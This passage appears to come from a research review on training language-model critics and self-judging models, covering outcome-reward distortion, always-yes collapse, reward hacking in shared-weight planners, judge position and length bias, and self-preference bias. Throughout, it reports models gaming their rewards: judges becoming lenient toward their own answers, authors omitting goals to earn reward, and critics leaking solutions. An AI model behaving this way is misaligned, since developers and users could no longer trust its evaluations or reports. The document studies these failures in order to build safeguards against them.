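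A test with the 3-billion-parameter models gives more direct evidence of damage. After stage one, the critic's verdicts were right 78.7 per cent of the time on MATH and 68.2 per cent on AQuA. When stage two used the outcome reward without the accuracy term or the drift penalty, these figures fell to 77.7 and 61.6. With both safeguards, they rose to 82.8 and 69.9, and the choice of outcome reward mattered much less. Final accuracy on MATH was 48.6 per cent with $r_{\text{refine}}$, 48.2 with $r_{\Delta}$ and 47.7 with $r_{\text{correction}}$.

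Outcome-trained critics did worst on harder problems from outside their training data. Xi and colleagues paired 7-billion-parameter critics with a stronger reasoning model as the policy and tested them on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The policy's first answers were right 21.6 per cent of the time, so a critic that passed every answer would have had the same verdict accuracy. CTRL's was 21.3 per cent. Even if all its correct verdicts were flags on wrong answers, it missed about 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The critic trained only by imitation did almost as badly, at 24.4 per cent, so the outcome reward mostly failed to correct an existing weakness. The critic given two-stage training reached 51.1 per cent.

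The remedy may not carry over to every task. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to writing interactive web pages, again with a fixed policy. Compared with an untrained cycle of critique and revision, the adapted method raised the score on one benchmark, WebRise, from 32.8 to 33.8, but lowered it on another, WebGen-Bench, from 31.1 to 28.5.

### The case for an outcome reward

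If the outcome reward distorts verdicts, a developer might drop it and reward the critic only for verdicts that match the labels. A critic with accurate verdicts may still give useless advice. *RefCritic* trained a critic by imitation on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its verdict accuracy was 80.6 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for the untrained model. But the policy solved only 15.0 per cent of the problems after revising on its advice, compared with 14.4 per cent without a critic. The critic often located an error and then made a vague suggestion or restated the problem.

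The verdict accuracy in that test may also overstate the critic's ability to judge answers. If the test answers had the same mix of right and wrong as the policy's usual output, a critic that marked every answer wrong would have scored about 86 per cent.

The 3-billion-parameter critics of Xi and colleagues show the same gap between judging and advising. On MATH, the stage-one critic judged far more accurately than CTRL, at 78.7 per cent against 69.3, but the policy's final accuracy was about the same, at 45.9 per cent with the stage-one critic and 46.1 with CTRL. When the researchers used the ground truth to decide which answers to send back, and the critics only for advice, results improved for all the methods they compared. Poor verdicts had therefore limited the benefit of advice that was at least partly useful.

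Meng and colleagues give an example in which good and bad advice earned the same accuracy reward because the critiques' verdicts were identical. Both critiques correctly reported that signing was broken on a web page for signing petitions. The first traced the fault to code that confused opening the petition with signing it, and the policy's revision then worked. The second suggested a change to how the dialog closed. The policy made that change too, but signing remained broken, so only a reward based on the revision would favour the first critique.

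The revised answer may also fail to reveal a critic's mistake. On a page for sharing chat messages, the critic flagged a selection feature that already worked. The policy made a harmless edit and the page still passed its tests, so the outcome did not show that the critic was wrong.

A designer can limit the outcome reward to cases in which the critic has earned it. In *RefCritic*, the critic gets 1 for an accurate verdict. If the answer was wrong and the critic flagged it, it also gets the share of eight revisions that come out right, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A pass then earns $q$ and a flag earns $(1-q)(1+\lambda a)$, so flagging earns more whenever

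$$q < \frac{1+\lambda a}{2+\lambda a}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this threshold lies between 1/2 and 2/3, however well or badly the policy revises. The critic therefore never gets more reward by staying silent about an answer that is probably wrong, but it has some incentive to flag answers that are slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

*RefCritic* first trained the critic on accuracy alone, then compared continuing that training with adding a reward for the policy's revised answer. On AIME 2025, the policy's success after revision was 19.6 per cent with accuracy alone and 21.2 per cent with the revision reward added. The figures were 21.7 and 23.0 on AIME 2024, and 53.6 and 55.7 on a set of Olympiad problems. The revision reward therefore added 1.3 to 2.1 points, while accuracy training had supplied most of the improvement over imitation. With a stronger reasoning model as the base,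 adding the revision reward helped on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered the results on the other two sets.

Meng and colleagues tested the combination with one 9-billion-parameter model that writes a web page, critiques it from the source code alone, and revises it. A browser then runs tests on both versions. The accuracy reward is the share of working requirements that the critic passes, minus the share of broken ones that it passes. If a page has both kinds, a critic that passes everything or fails everything earns zero. The improvement reward is the average test score of three revisions minus the score of the first page. As with $r_{\Delta}$, subtracting the first page's score does not change how critiques of the same page rank.

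| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Accuracy first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Training on accuracy for 15 updates and then on both rewards gave the best final pages. Training on the improvement reward alone gave the largest increase from first page to revision, 11.9 points on WebGen-Bench. That increase fits the view that an outcome reward teaches repair, but this run also had the worst first pages, which left more to repair. The model uses the same parameters for all three roles, so training the critic also changes how it writes its first page. Meng and colleagues report a single score for each variant without error bars, so a difference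 of a point or two is weak evidence that one variant is better.

Critique also has to improve the answer more than a second attempt without it would. Meng and colleagues trained a version of their system that revised its pages without critique. It scored 40.0 on WebRise, close to the full system's 41.5, but only 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, where the full system scored 38.9. The critic's benefit therefore varied widely between two benchmarks for the same kind of work.

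For writing tasks without ground truth, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* measured how much of the improvement came from revision alone. The policy's first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench. Revising with a critic rewarded only when a judge preferred the revision raised the score by 2.11 points, but revising with no critique raised it by 0.97, so almost half the improvement did not need the critic. Revising with critiques taken from other tasks raised it by only 0.55.

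The researchers then built a reward based on the whole revision. Their judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision, and scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy follows the critique, and whether that aspect of the text improves. A critic trained on this reward produced a gain of 2.78 points, compared with 1.90 for one trained on the judged quality of its critiques without regard to the revision.

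This critic also worked better when it was trained with the policy it was helping to train. When the researchers used critiques to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy gained 3.63 points with a critic trained with that policy and 2.29 points with one trained with a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. The reward still depends on a judge's assessment, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. It agreed with the original judge on 77.9 per cent of the comparisons in which both had a preference.

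### Advice or answers

A critic can also raise its outcome reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in its critique. In the meeting-room example, it could write out a corrected program instead of explaining that a meeting ending at ten does not overlap with one starting at ten. A successful revision earns the critic the same reward either way, and the policy is less likely to make a mistake if it only has to copy the program.

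Suppose the critic's own solution has a chance $s$ of being right and the policy always copies it. The critic's expected reward is then $s$ if it flags the policy's first answer and $q$ if it passes it, so it does best to flag whenever its own solution is more likely to be right than that answer. A capable critic would have little reason to stay silent about faults, but it would be working as a second solver. A person reading its critique would get another answer to take on trust, but no explanation of what was wrong with the first. The method would also stop helping on problems the critic could not solve.

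*RefCritic* uses rules to filter the data for the imitation stage, removing critiques that might leak a solution. It also gives the policy only the critic's suggestions, without the long reasoning that precedes them. But the formula for the later reinforcement learning contains no penalty for leakage, so a critic that started leaking solutions during that stage would be rewarded for it.

Some of the benefit in *RefCritic* cannot come from leaked answers. In one test, the critic only filtered 64 sampled answers before a majority vote, so the policy never saw a critique. With the stronger base model, filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 62.0 to 68.1 per cent. The verdicts were therefore useful, but this test does not show how the written suggestions worked.

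Xi and colleagues do not describe screening the critiques for leaked answers. They used GPT-4o and reference solutions to assess 600 critiques that had led to a successful repair. GPT-4o rated 96.2 per cent as having the right verdict and 93.3 per cent as high in quality. The sample excludes critiques that failed, and a critique that dictates the right answer might also be rated highly.

Another of their results makes wholesale copying less likely. Their 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter policy on MATH-500 from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent. Before any training as a critic, a model of the critic's size solved only 45.7 per cent of the MATH problems, so the policy's accuracy would probably have fallen if it had copied the critic's solutions throughout. The critic could still have supplied answers only on problems where it was confident.

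*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* prompts the critic not to rewrite the response. The reward may still encourage rewriting, because it rises when the policy follows the advice, and exact wording is easy to follow. The test with critiques from other tasks does not show whether the gain comes from supplied text or from diagnosis, since both would be useless when taken from the wrong task. A more direct test would be to remove ready-made answers and passages from the critiques and measure how much of the gain remained.

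For web pages, Meng and colleagues deliberately ask the critic for much of the solution. It must name an input or action that breaks the page, the fault in the code, and a concrete change that would fix it. The critique explains why the page fails, but the policy still has to write the new code and sometimes fails to. In one case, the policy wrote two revisions from the same correct advice to connect a missing event handler, and only one added it. Averaging the reward over several revisions reduces the effect of such failures on the critic's reward.

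Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, make solving the problem the critic's official task. Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer a mathematics problem, and critics read those answers and submit their own. Leaving aside a small bonus for brevity, a critic's advantage is

$$A = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G),$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of the first three answers that were right. If all three were wrong, a right answer from the critic gets +2 and a wrong one gets 0. If all three were right, a right answer gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2. The critic therefore learns most from correcting the others or from spoiling their work. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 41.9 per cent. There is no verdict for leniency to distort in this design, but the critic's output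 also does not have to tell anyone where the earlier answers went wrong.

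## One model as both author and judge

A developer who has no tests for a task can have a model score its own answers and then train it on the scores. This is the self-score reward, in this case with the policy and the critic sharing one set of weights, so each training step can change both the model's answers and how it judges them.

### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose the model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and then gives it the score $R_\theta(x,y)$. The score carries the subscript $\theta$ because the same parameters produce it. Training tries to raise the average score,

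$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

and by the product rule its gradient splits in two:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{author term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{judge term}}.$$

The author term makes well-scored answers more likely. The judge term leaves the answers alone and raises the scores they get.

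Suppose a model is given the request for three bullet points used by Dash and colleagues. It writes three with probability $p$ and four otherwise. As judge, it always accepts three and wrongly accepts four with probability $r$, so its expected score is $p + (1-p)r$. With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.3$, raising $p$ by one percentage point adds 0.7 points to the score, and raising $r$ by one point adds 0.5. With $p$ still at 0.5 and $r = 0.8$, the same changes add 0.2 and 0.5. The model therefore gains less from writing better as the judge becomes more lenient, and it gains nothing at $r = 1$.

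Standard policy-gradient code computes only the author term. It treats the model's verdict on an answer as a plain number, like the reward $R$ in REINFORCE, and no gradient flows through that number. To include the judge term, the code would also have to reinforce the verdict's tokens, rewarding the model for each "yes" it gives as judge. A developer could do this accidentally by reinforcing the answer and its verdict as a single output.

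The judge can drift even when its tokens receive no gradient. If $g$ is the author term and $\eta$ the step size, one update changes the score of any answer $y'$ by roughly

$$\Delta R(x',y') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(x',y') \cdot g.$$

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which is unlikely when both roles use the same weights. The author term doesn't favour a more lenient judge over a stricter one, so the judge could drift either way. It may drift towards leniency if making an answer more likely also makes the model more likely to accept it. Self-judged scores can also rise because the policy learns to write more convincing errors, as Zhou's test with a frozen judge showed.

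### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained Command R7B, one of the company's smaller language models, on 56,339 prompts with requirements such as length limits and compulsory keywords. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight items, and Command R7B scored its own answers against it. A program can check such requirements exactly, but the researchers kept it out of the training and used it only to measure the results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts.

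Command R7B scored 73.9 per cent on IFEval before training. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, with no safeguards, it scored 55.1 per cent, although the measured reward had improved. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the judge says "yes" to almost every item, regardless of the answer it is judging.

Researchers give two reasons why a self-judging model is prone to leniency. The first is correlated priors, meaning that the model has the same blind spots as author and as judge. It may therefore judge a fixed test set well but misjudge the current policy's answers, which are the ones it has to score. The second is gradient coupling. Writing better answers and giving kinder verdicts both raise the score, and both depend on the same parameters, so ordinary training doesn't favor one over the other.

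The judge term may not have contributed to the judge's leniency. Dash and colleagues say that the two roles were optimised jointly on the verifier's own reward, but the published algorithm for their full method has no term that rewards a "yes". If the run without safeguards used the same code, the judge became more lenient only through changes to the weights that the two roles share.

The model ended far below its starting point, even though a judge that accepts everything should stop the learning, since equal rewards give zero advantages. A plausible explanation is that group relative policy optimisation magnifies whatever differences remain. Dash and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. If seven get full marks and the eighth loses one item because of a random error by the judge, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, however little that item was worth. The update then follows noise,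 and the researchers used no penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Four safeguards

The full Soft-SVeRL method adds four things to this loop. The simplest is repeated voting, in which the model judges each item several times and the share of "yes" votes replaces a single verdict.

The model also trains as a judge on a fixed set of answers whose correct verdicts, called gold labels, are known in advance. It earns an accuracy reward for matching them. This gives the judge a standard that does not depend on what the current policy tends to write.

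Gold labels may not cover the mistakes that the policy makes later in training, so the method adds replay, which is practice on the policy's recent answers. The labels for replay come from the model's own votes. An item counts as met if at least 75 per cent of the votes are "yes" and as unmet if at most 37.5 per cent are, and the method discards anything in between. An item therefore needs three "yes" votes out of three, or at least six out of eight, to count as met.

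Voting filters out random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the votes are independent and the judge wrongly marks an unmet item as met 30 per cent of the time, the item gets a false positive label 2.7 per cent of the time with three votes and 1.1 per cent with eight. If the judge is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the figures are 73 and 96 per cent. More votes therefore make a consistent error look more certain, and only the gold labels can correct it.

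The last safeguard is a penalty on "yes" votes. Dash and colleagues derive it from the policy that would be optimal for a given judge if the policy also had to stay close to a reference model. With $\beta$ for the strength of that tie, the judge's influence on the log-probability of a good answer $y$ under this policy is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big),$$

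where the gradient acts on the judge's scores and the reference model stays fixed. The subtracted average cancels any rise in score that all answers share, so a judge that softens across the board gains nothing. The penalty approximates this subtraction. It takes the answers that failed at least one item, finds the items on them that received any "yes" votes, and lowers the chance of a "yes" there.

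This selection has two weaknesses. First, an answer with four bullet points fails one item but may rightly pass another for mentioning Paris, and the penalty also discourages that correct "yes". Second, the penalty does not apply to answers that pass every item, so it can slow a collapse but cannot reverse one once the judge accepts everything.

Each variant in the table trained for 100 steps.

| Variant | IFEval, per cent |
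|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Gold labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Replay added | 76.27 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02 |

The gain from a lighter penalty fits the point about correct verdicts, and Dash and colleagues likewise suggest that a heavy penalty suppresses approvals that the author needs to learn from. But the individual gains are small. A gain of 0.75 points is about four of the 541 prompts, and the researchers reported the best run from several learning rates for each setting. All four variants include gold labels and a penalty, so the table does not show what either contributes alone. The total gain of 3.1 points is better supported than any individual gain, but it comes from runs a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is still unclear whether the safeguards would hold for 400 steps.

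### A weak judge and a softening judge

The untrained Command R7B may have been a poor judge. Dash and colleagues tested this by keeping the original model as a fixed judge while a copy trained against it. After 200 steps the copy scored 73.83 per cent, very close to its starting score. It reached 82.41 per cent when the fixed judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger outside model, and 84.00 per cent with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge gave the copy no useful training signal, but it did no damage as long as it stayed fixed. A frozen judge can still favour outputs that resemble its own.

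A fixed judge can be useful without being very accurate. On answers from the original model, GPT-OSS-20B passed 87 per cent of the items that were met and 28 per cent of those that were not, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.7. Training on its verdicts still raised the IFEval score by 8.5 points in 200 steps and by 10.3 in 500.

The safeguarded self-judge beat the fixed copy of the original model, 77.0 per cent to 73.8, in half as many steps. Part of that advantage may come from the gold labels, since the self-judge was trained on them and the fixed copy was not. A fairer comparison would train a separate copy on the same labels, freeze it, and then use it as the judge. Dash and colleagues do not report this comparison.

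A much smaller experiment suggests that a judge trained alongside the policy can become unreliable even when the two share no weights. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, trained two small, separate networks, a policy that writes sequences of four symbols and a judge that scores them. Only 4,096 sequences are possible, so he could compute the true quality of the policy's output exactly. When both networks learned together, true quality stopped rising after the first round in most runs, while the judge's scores kept climbing.

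| How the judge changed | True quality at the end | Rank correlation of judge's scores with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated alongside the policy | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with periodic correction from labelled examples | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Corrected continuously towards true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge kept it accurate but hardly improved the policy, much as with the fixed copy of Command R7B. Updating the judge slowly worked better than either extreme. Sarr suggests that slower updates give the policy time to explore before the judge adapts to a narrowing range of outputs. The experiment shows that the problem can arise without shared weights. It gives little indication of how large the problem would be in practice, because it involves no language and its figures are averages over a few runs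 (five for the basic loop).

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, describe the method as a series of rounds in which the model scores its own answers one at a time, the developer uses the scores to form pairs, and training shifts probability from the worse answer in each pair to the better one. The scores are fixed before training begins, so the training objective applies only to the model's answers, and the scoring cannot become more lenient within a round. The updated model then scores the next round's answers, so its scoring can drift from one round to the next.

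Nothing in that scheme trains the model to judge well. Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed meta-rewarding language models, in which the model also assesses its own judgments and is trained to prefer the better ones. Ou and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3-8B, without the supervised training that the original methods start with. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with a reference model's and the score is corrected for length. The model won 52.4 per cent of comparisons before this training, 51.3 per cent after self-rewarding and 54.7 per cent after meta-rewarding.

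Their own method, SERL, reached 59.9 per cent by replacing scores with comparisons. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times. Apart from a correction for length, each answer's reward is its share of all the wins. These shares always add up to the same total, so the judge cannot raise every reward at once, which rules out always-yes collapse.

The judge can still go wrong in another way, because its reward depends on consistency. A verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 if the two answers are tied. If the answers always appear in the same order, a judge that always picks the second one in the prompt gets the full reward without reading them. The fourth answer beats the third, the third beats the second, and so on, so every verdict agrees with the resulting ranking.

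SERL prevents this by swapping the order in half of the comparisons, so a judge that always picks the same position leaves all four answers tied and earns no reward. When Ou and colleagues removed the swap, the judge came to prefer the second position, and the AlpacaEval score fell to 54.0. When they removed the correction for length, the model's summaries grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few rounds, compared with about 600 with the correction.

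Rewarding the judge for consistency did help, since the score was only 54.5 without that reward. But it rewards any stable preference, sound or not. The designers could correct for position and length because they knew about those biases. A judge with an unknown bias would get the same reward, and the language model that scores AlpacaEval might share that bias.

### Training on agreement

Some systems use no verdict and instead reward an answer when the model's other answers agree with it. Let $\pi(a)$ be the chance that the model gives answer $a$. With many samples, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. The other samples act as the judge, and because they come from the same distribution as the answer being judged, the author and judge terms of the gradient are equal. Code that leaves out the judge term therefore takes a step half as large in the same direction. The expected reward is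 highest when the model always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied such a reward in self-play, where one 4-billion-parameter model writes short Python programs and also predicts what they print. They rewarded its predictions either for matching the true output or for agreeing across sixteen attempts. They rewarded its programs more when its predictions failed, measured against either the true output or the output the model had claimed for the program. They also varied a gate that admitted a program to training only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. Before training, the model could predict about 14 per cent of outputs.

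| Reward for predictions | Standard for the program's author | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.007 |

Without the gate, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy nearly reached its maximum of 1.0 within about 200 steps. The model agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong. Even the true-output reward failed, because the training set filled with programs whose output changes from run to run. In a simpler language with only one possible output per program, the true-output reward left accuracy near its starting level of about 0.53, while the agreement reward still lowered it, to 0.18 in the worst case.

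A developer who watched only held-out accuracy would have had little warning of the failure. When the gate let through 5 per cent of the faulty programs, the gap on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 when the gate let through 20 per cent, but 0.004 at 40 per cent.

Pu and colleagues conclude that control over the training tasks matters more than the choice of reward. They relate this to work by He and colleagues (2026), who argue that a model can learn from its own confidence if that confidence tracks correctness at the start, but fails otherwise. Zhou's experiment limits this conclusion. School mathematics problems have definite answers and would pass any such screening of the tasks, yet the model's approval of its own wrong answers rose sharply. Its true accuracy stayed flat instead of collapsing,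 so well-posed tasks may protect a model's ability without keeping its judgments of its own answers accurate.

### Can shared weights restrain the author?

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that sharing weights can make reward hacking harder, where reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, has three roles. As author, it translates a planning problem from ordinary language into a formal one that a planning program can solve. The author earns reward when the program finds a plan, so it can cheat by leaving out a goal or a constraint. As judge, the model predicts whether the program will succeed, and as editor, it repairs failed translations. All three roles share a backbone that contains about 95 per cent of the parameters.

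Their argument concerns small changes to the parameters that raise the author's reward without making the translations more correct. In a separate model, all $P$ of the author's parameters can move without affecting the judge. In a shared model, most changes would also disturb judging or editing, and the training for those tasks resists them. Let $h$ be the number of parameters that belong to the author alone and $k$ the number of backbone directions that affect neither of the other roles. The largest expected gain from hacking, for a change of fixed size, then grows as

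$$\sigma\sqrt{P} \ \text{ with separate models,} \qquad \sigma\sqrt{h+k} \ \text{ with a shared backbone,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical strength of the incentive to hack in any one direction. The main theorem sets $k$ to zero. The author's private share is about 1.7 per cent of the parameters, so sharing would cut the possible gain by a factor of about eight. If half the backbone were free to move, the factor would be only 1.4.

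The assumption that $k$ is zero is strong. A full training run makes about 12,000 calls to the planning program, which yield at most a few tens of thousands of judging and editing gradients if each verdict or repair supplies one, while the backbone has more than six billion directions. These numbers do not refute the theorem, because it concerns an average over all possible tasks, but a run of that length cannot have constrained most of the backbone's directions. The proof also assumes that the incentive to hack points equally in all directions, whereas a real exploit such as dropping a goal might depend on only a few.

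A third assumption matters most for self-judging. The theorem covers only changes that leave the judge as it was, so it excludes always-yes collapse, which is a change in the judge. The author's updates can alter the judge's weights when the two share a backbone, but not when they are separate models.

The Cohere result is still compatible with the formula. Zhang and colleagues train their judge on whether the planning program actually succeeded, and its loss rises if it becomes too generous. The judge in the Cohere run that collapsed had no such training, so every direction in the backbone was free to change. In that case $k$ is the size of the whole backbone, $h + k$ is about equal to $P$, and sharing offers no protection. The gold labels in Soft-SVeRL supply the missing constraint, and the model improved with them. The judging task can constrain the author only if something outside the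 model determines which verdicts are right.

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues give clearer evidence for using a judge than for sharing weights. Among the translations that the program could solve, 6.4 per cent misstated the original task in the full system, compared with 33.3 per cent without the judge. In the domain where the researchers compared shared and separate weights, the shared model solved 71 per cent of the problems, while three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved none. Successful reward hacking would have produced many solved problems but few faithful translations. The author trained alone also solved none, so the separate models may have failed to learn. The paper's figures for this domain are also hard to reconcile, because an author and editor without a judge score zero in one comparison, but what appears to be the same system produces 13 per cent faithful solutions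 in another.

The judge's usefulness may not last either. Among translations that the program could solve, the judge gave faithful ones an average score of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48, although both kinds had the same training label. A judge that learned those labels perfectly would score both groups at 1. The signal that helped keep the author faithful therefore came from the judge's remaining errors, and better training on the same labels could remove it.

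## Preference for one's own work

A critic that is the same model as the policy, or a closely related one, might rate the policy's answers above equally good answers from elsewhere, even when nothing in its reward encourages this. Researchers have mostly measured this bias in finished models, not during training, so their results show how a critic may behave before it is trained with a shared reward.

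### Four tendencies that look alike

Suppose a model writes the faulty meeting-room program and later approves it in review. It may have recognised its own code, or it may simply favour programs written in that style. It may have judged the program leniently because the conversation presented it as the model's earlier reply. Or it may have missed the fault for the same reason it made the mistake.

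Self-recognition, self-preference, family bias and self-attribution bias each need their own kind of experiment. Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own text from that of others. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others, and family bias extends that tendency to related models. Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate the same output more favorably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own.

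| Tendency | What the experiment varies | What it must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Who wrote the text | The task and the quality, so that being the best answer is no clue to authorship |
| Self-preference | Whether the judge or an unrelated model wrote the text | The quality and the way the prompt presents the text |
| Family bias | Whether a relative of the judge or an unrelated model wrote the text | The same, with the judge's own texts left out |
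| Self-attribution bias | How the prompt presents the text | The text itself |

Models can also be related through their training data. In preference leakage, a judge favours models trained on data it generated or selected, even if they come from another developer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) defines a family more narrowly, as models from the same line, such as Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B. Pombal, Rei and Martins add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or on one another's outputs.

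### Recognition and familiarity

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises two explanations of self-preference, both from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri explained the preference by familiarity. In their account, a judge gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so it could favour that text without recognising it.

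Later tests of recognition gave conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to pick out their own answers chose whichever seemed best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models were asked whether they had written a text. Because there were ten equally common authors, always answering no would have been right 90 per cent of the time, and most of the models did worse than that. When asked to name the author, the models did little better than chance.

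A model may respond differently to its own text even when it cannot identify it as its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy, meaning it was more confident about the next token, when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In a separate test, a model could often report that someone else had inserted the start of its reply, but this ability relied on a different internal mechanism. Asking a judge who wrote a text is therefore a poor way to test whether authorship affects its verdict.

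### When a strong model is right about itself

A model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two possibilities with a simple model of a comparison. Let $\delta$ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards itself. The judge prefers its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A high win rate could come from either term, so they subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give:

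$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

They estimate the subtracted part with gold labels, the majority verdicts of three strong models from other families. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for instance, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 per cent of the time. By the gold labels, its answers were better 54.5 per cent of the time, so it slightly underrated them even though it chose them more than half the time. The gold labels matched human judgments in 74 of 100 sampled comparisons.

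Gold labels correct for differences in quality, but not for guessing. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers 50 per cent of the time. If those answers deserve to win only 5 per cent of the time, its DBG score is 45 points, even though it has no preference for its own work. Guessing probably explains much of the 41.7 that Chen and colleagues report for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, whose opponent had 70 billion. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

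In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for guessing. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's and measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference as self-preference. They applied this control to re-runs of four earlier studies, totalling 37,448 evaluation pairs. The control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

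The remaining preference varied between models and tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent of its vote, 23.3 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the excess was only 0.3 points. The effect reversed in the re-run of the summary-writing test by Panickssery and her co-authors. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of one set of news articles 49.2 per cent of its vote, 17.8 points less than it gave to other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 provided the labels for this re-run, so they depend on how well it judges summaries.

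### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to remove the confound is to compare only answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts. They then paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model compared its own answers with similarly scored answers from other models, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

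Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing itself in 74.1 per cent of its pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent.

The baseline corrects for a judge's indecision but not for its general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, which Yang and colleagues intended it to remove. By definition, it counts every pair of outside answers in both directions, so it always equals half the rate at which the judge makes a stable choice. A model that likes long answers and writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself. Such tastes can matter a good deal. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sides' answers in one style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from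 18.7 to 7.2.

Chae and colleagues removed style altogether by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and the judges rated these selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

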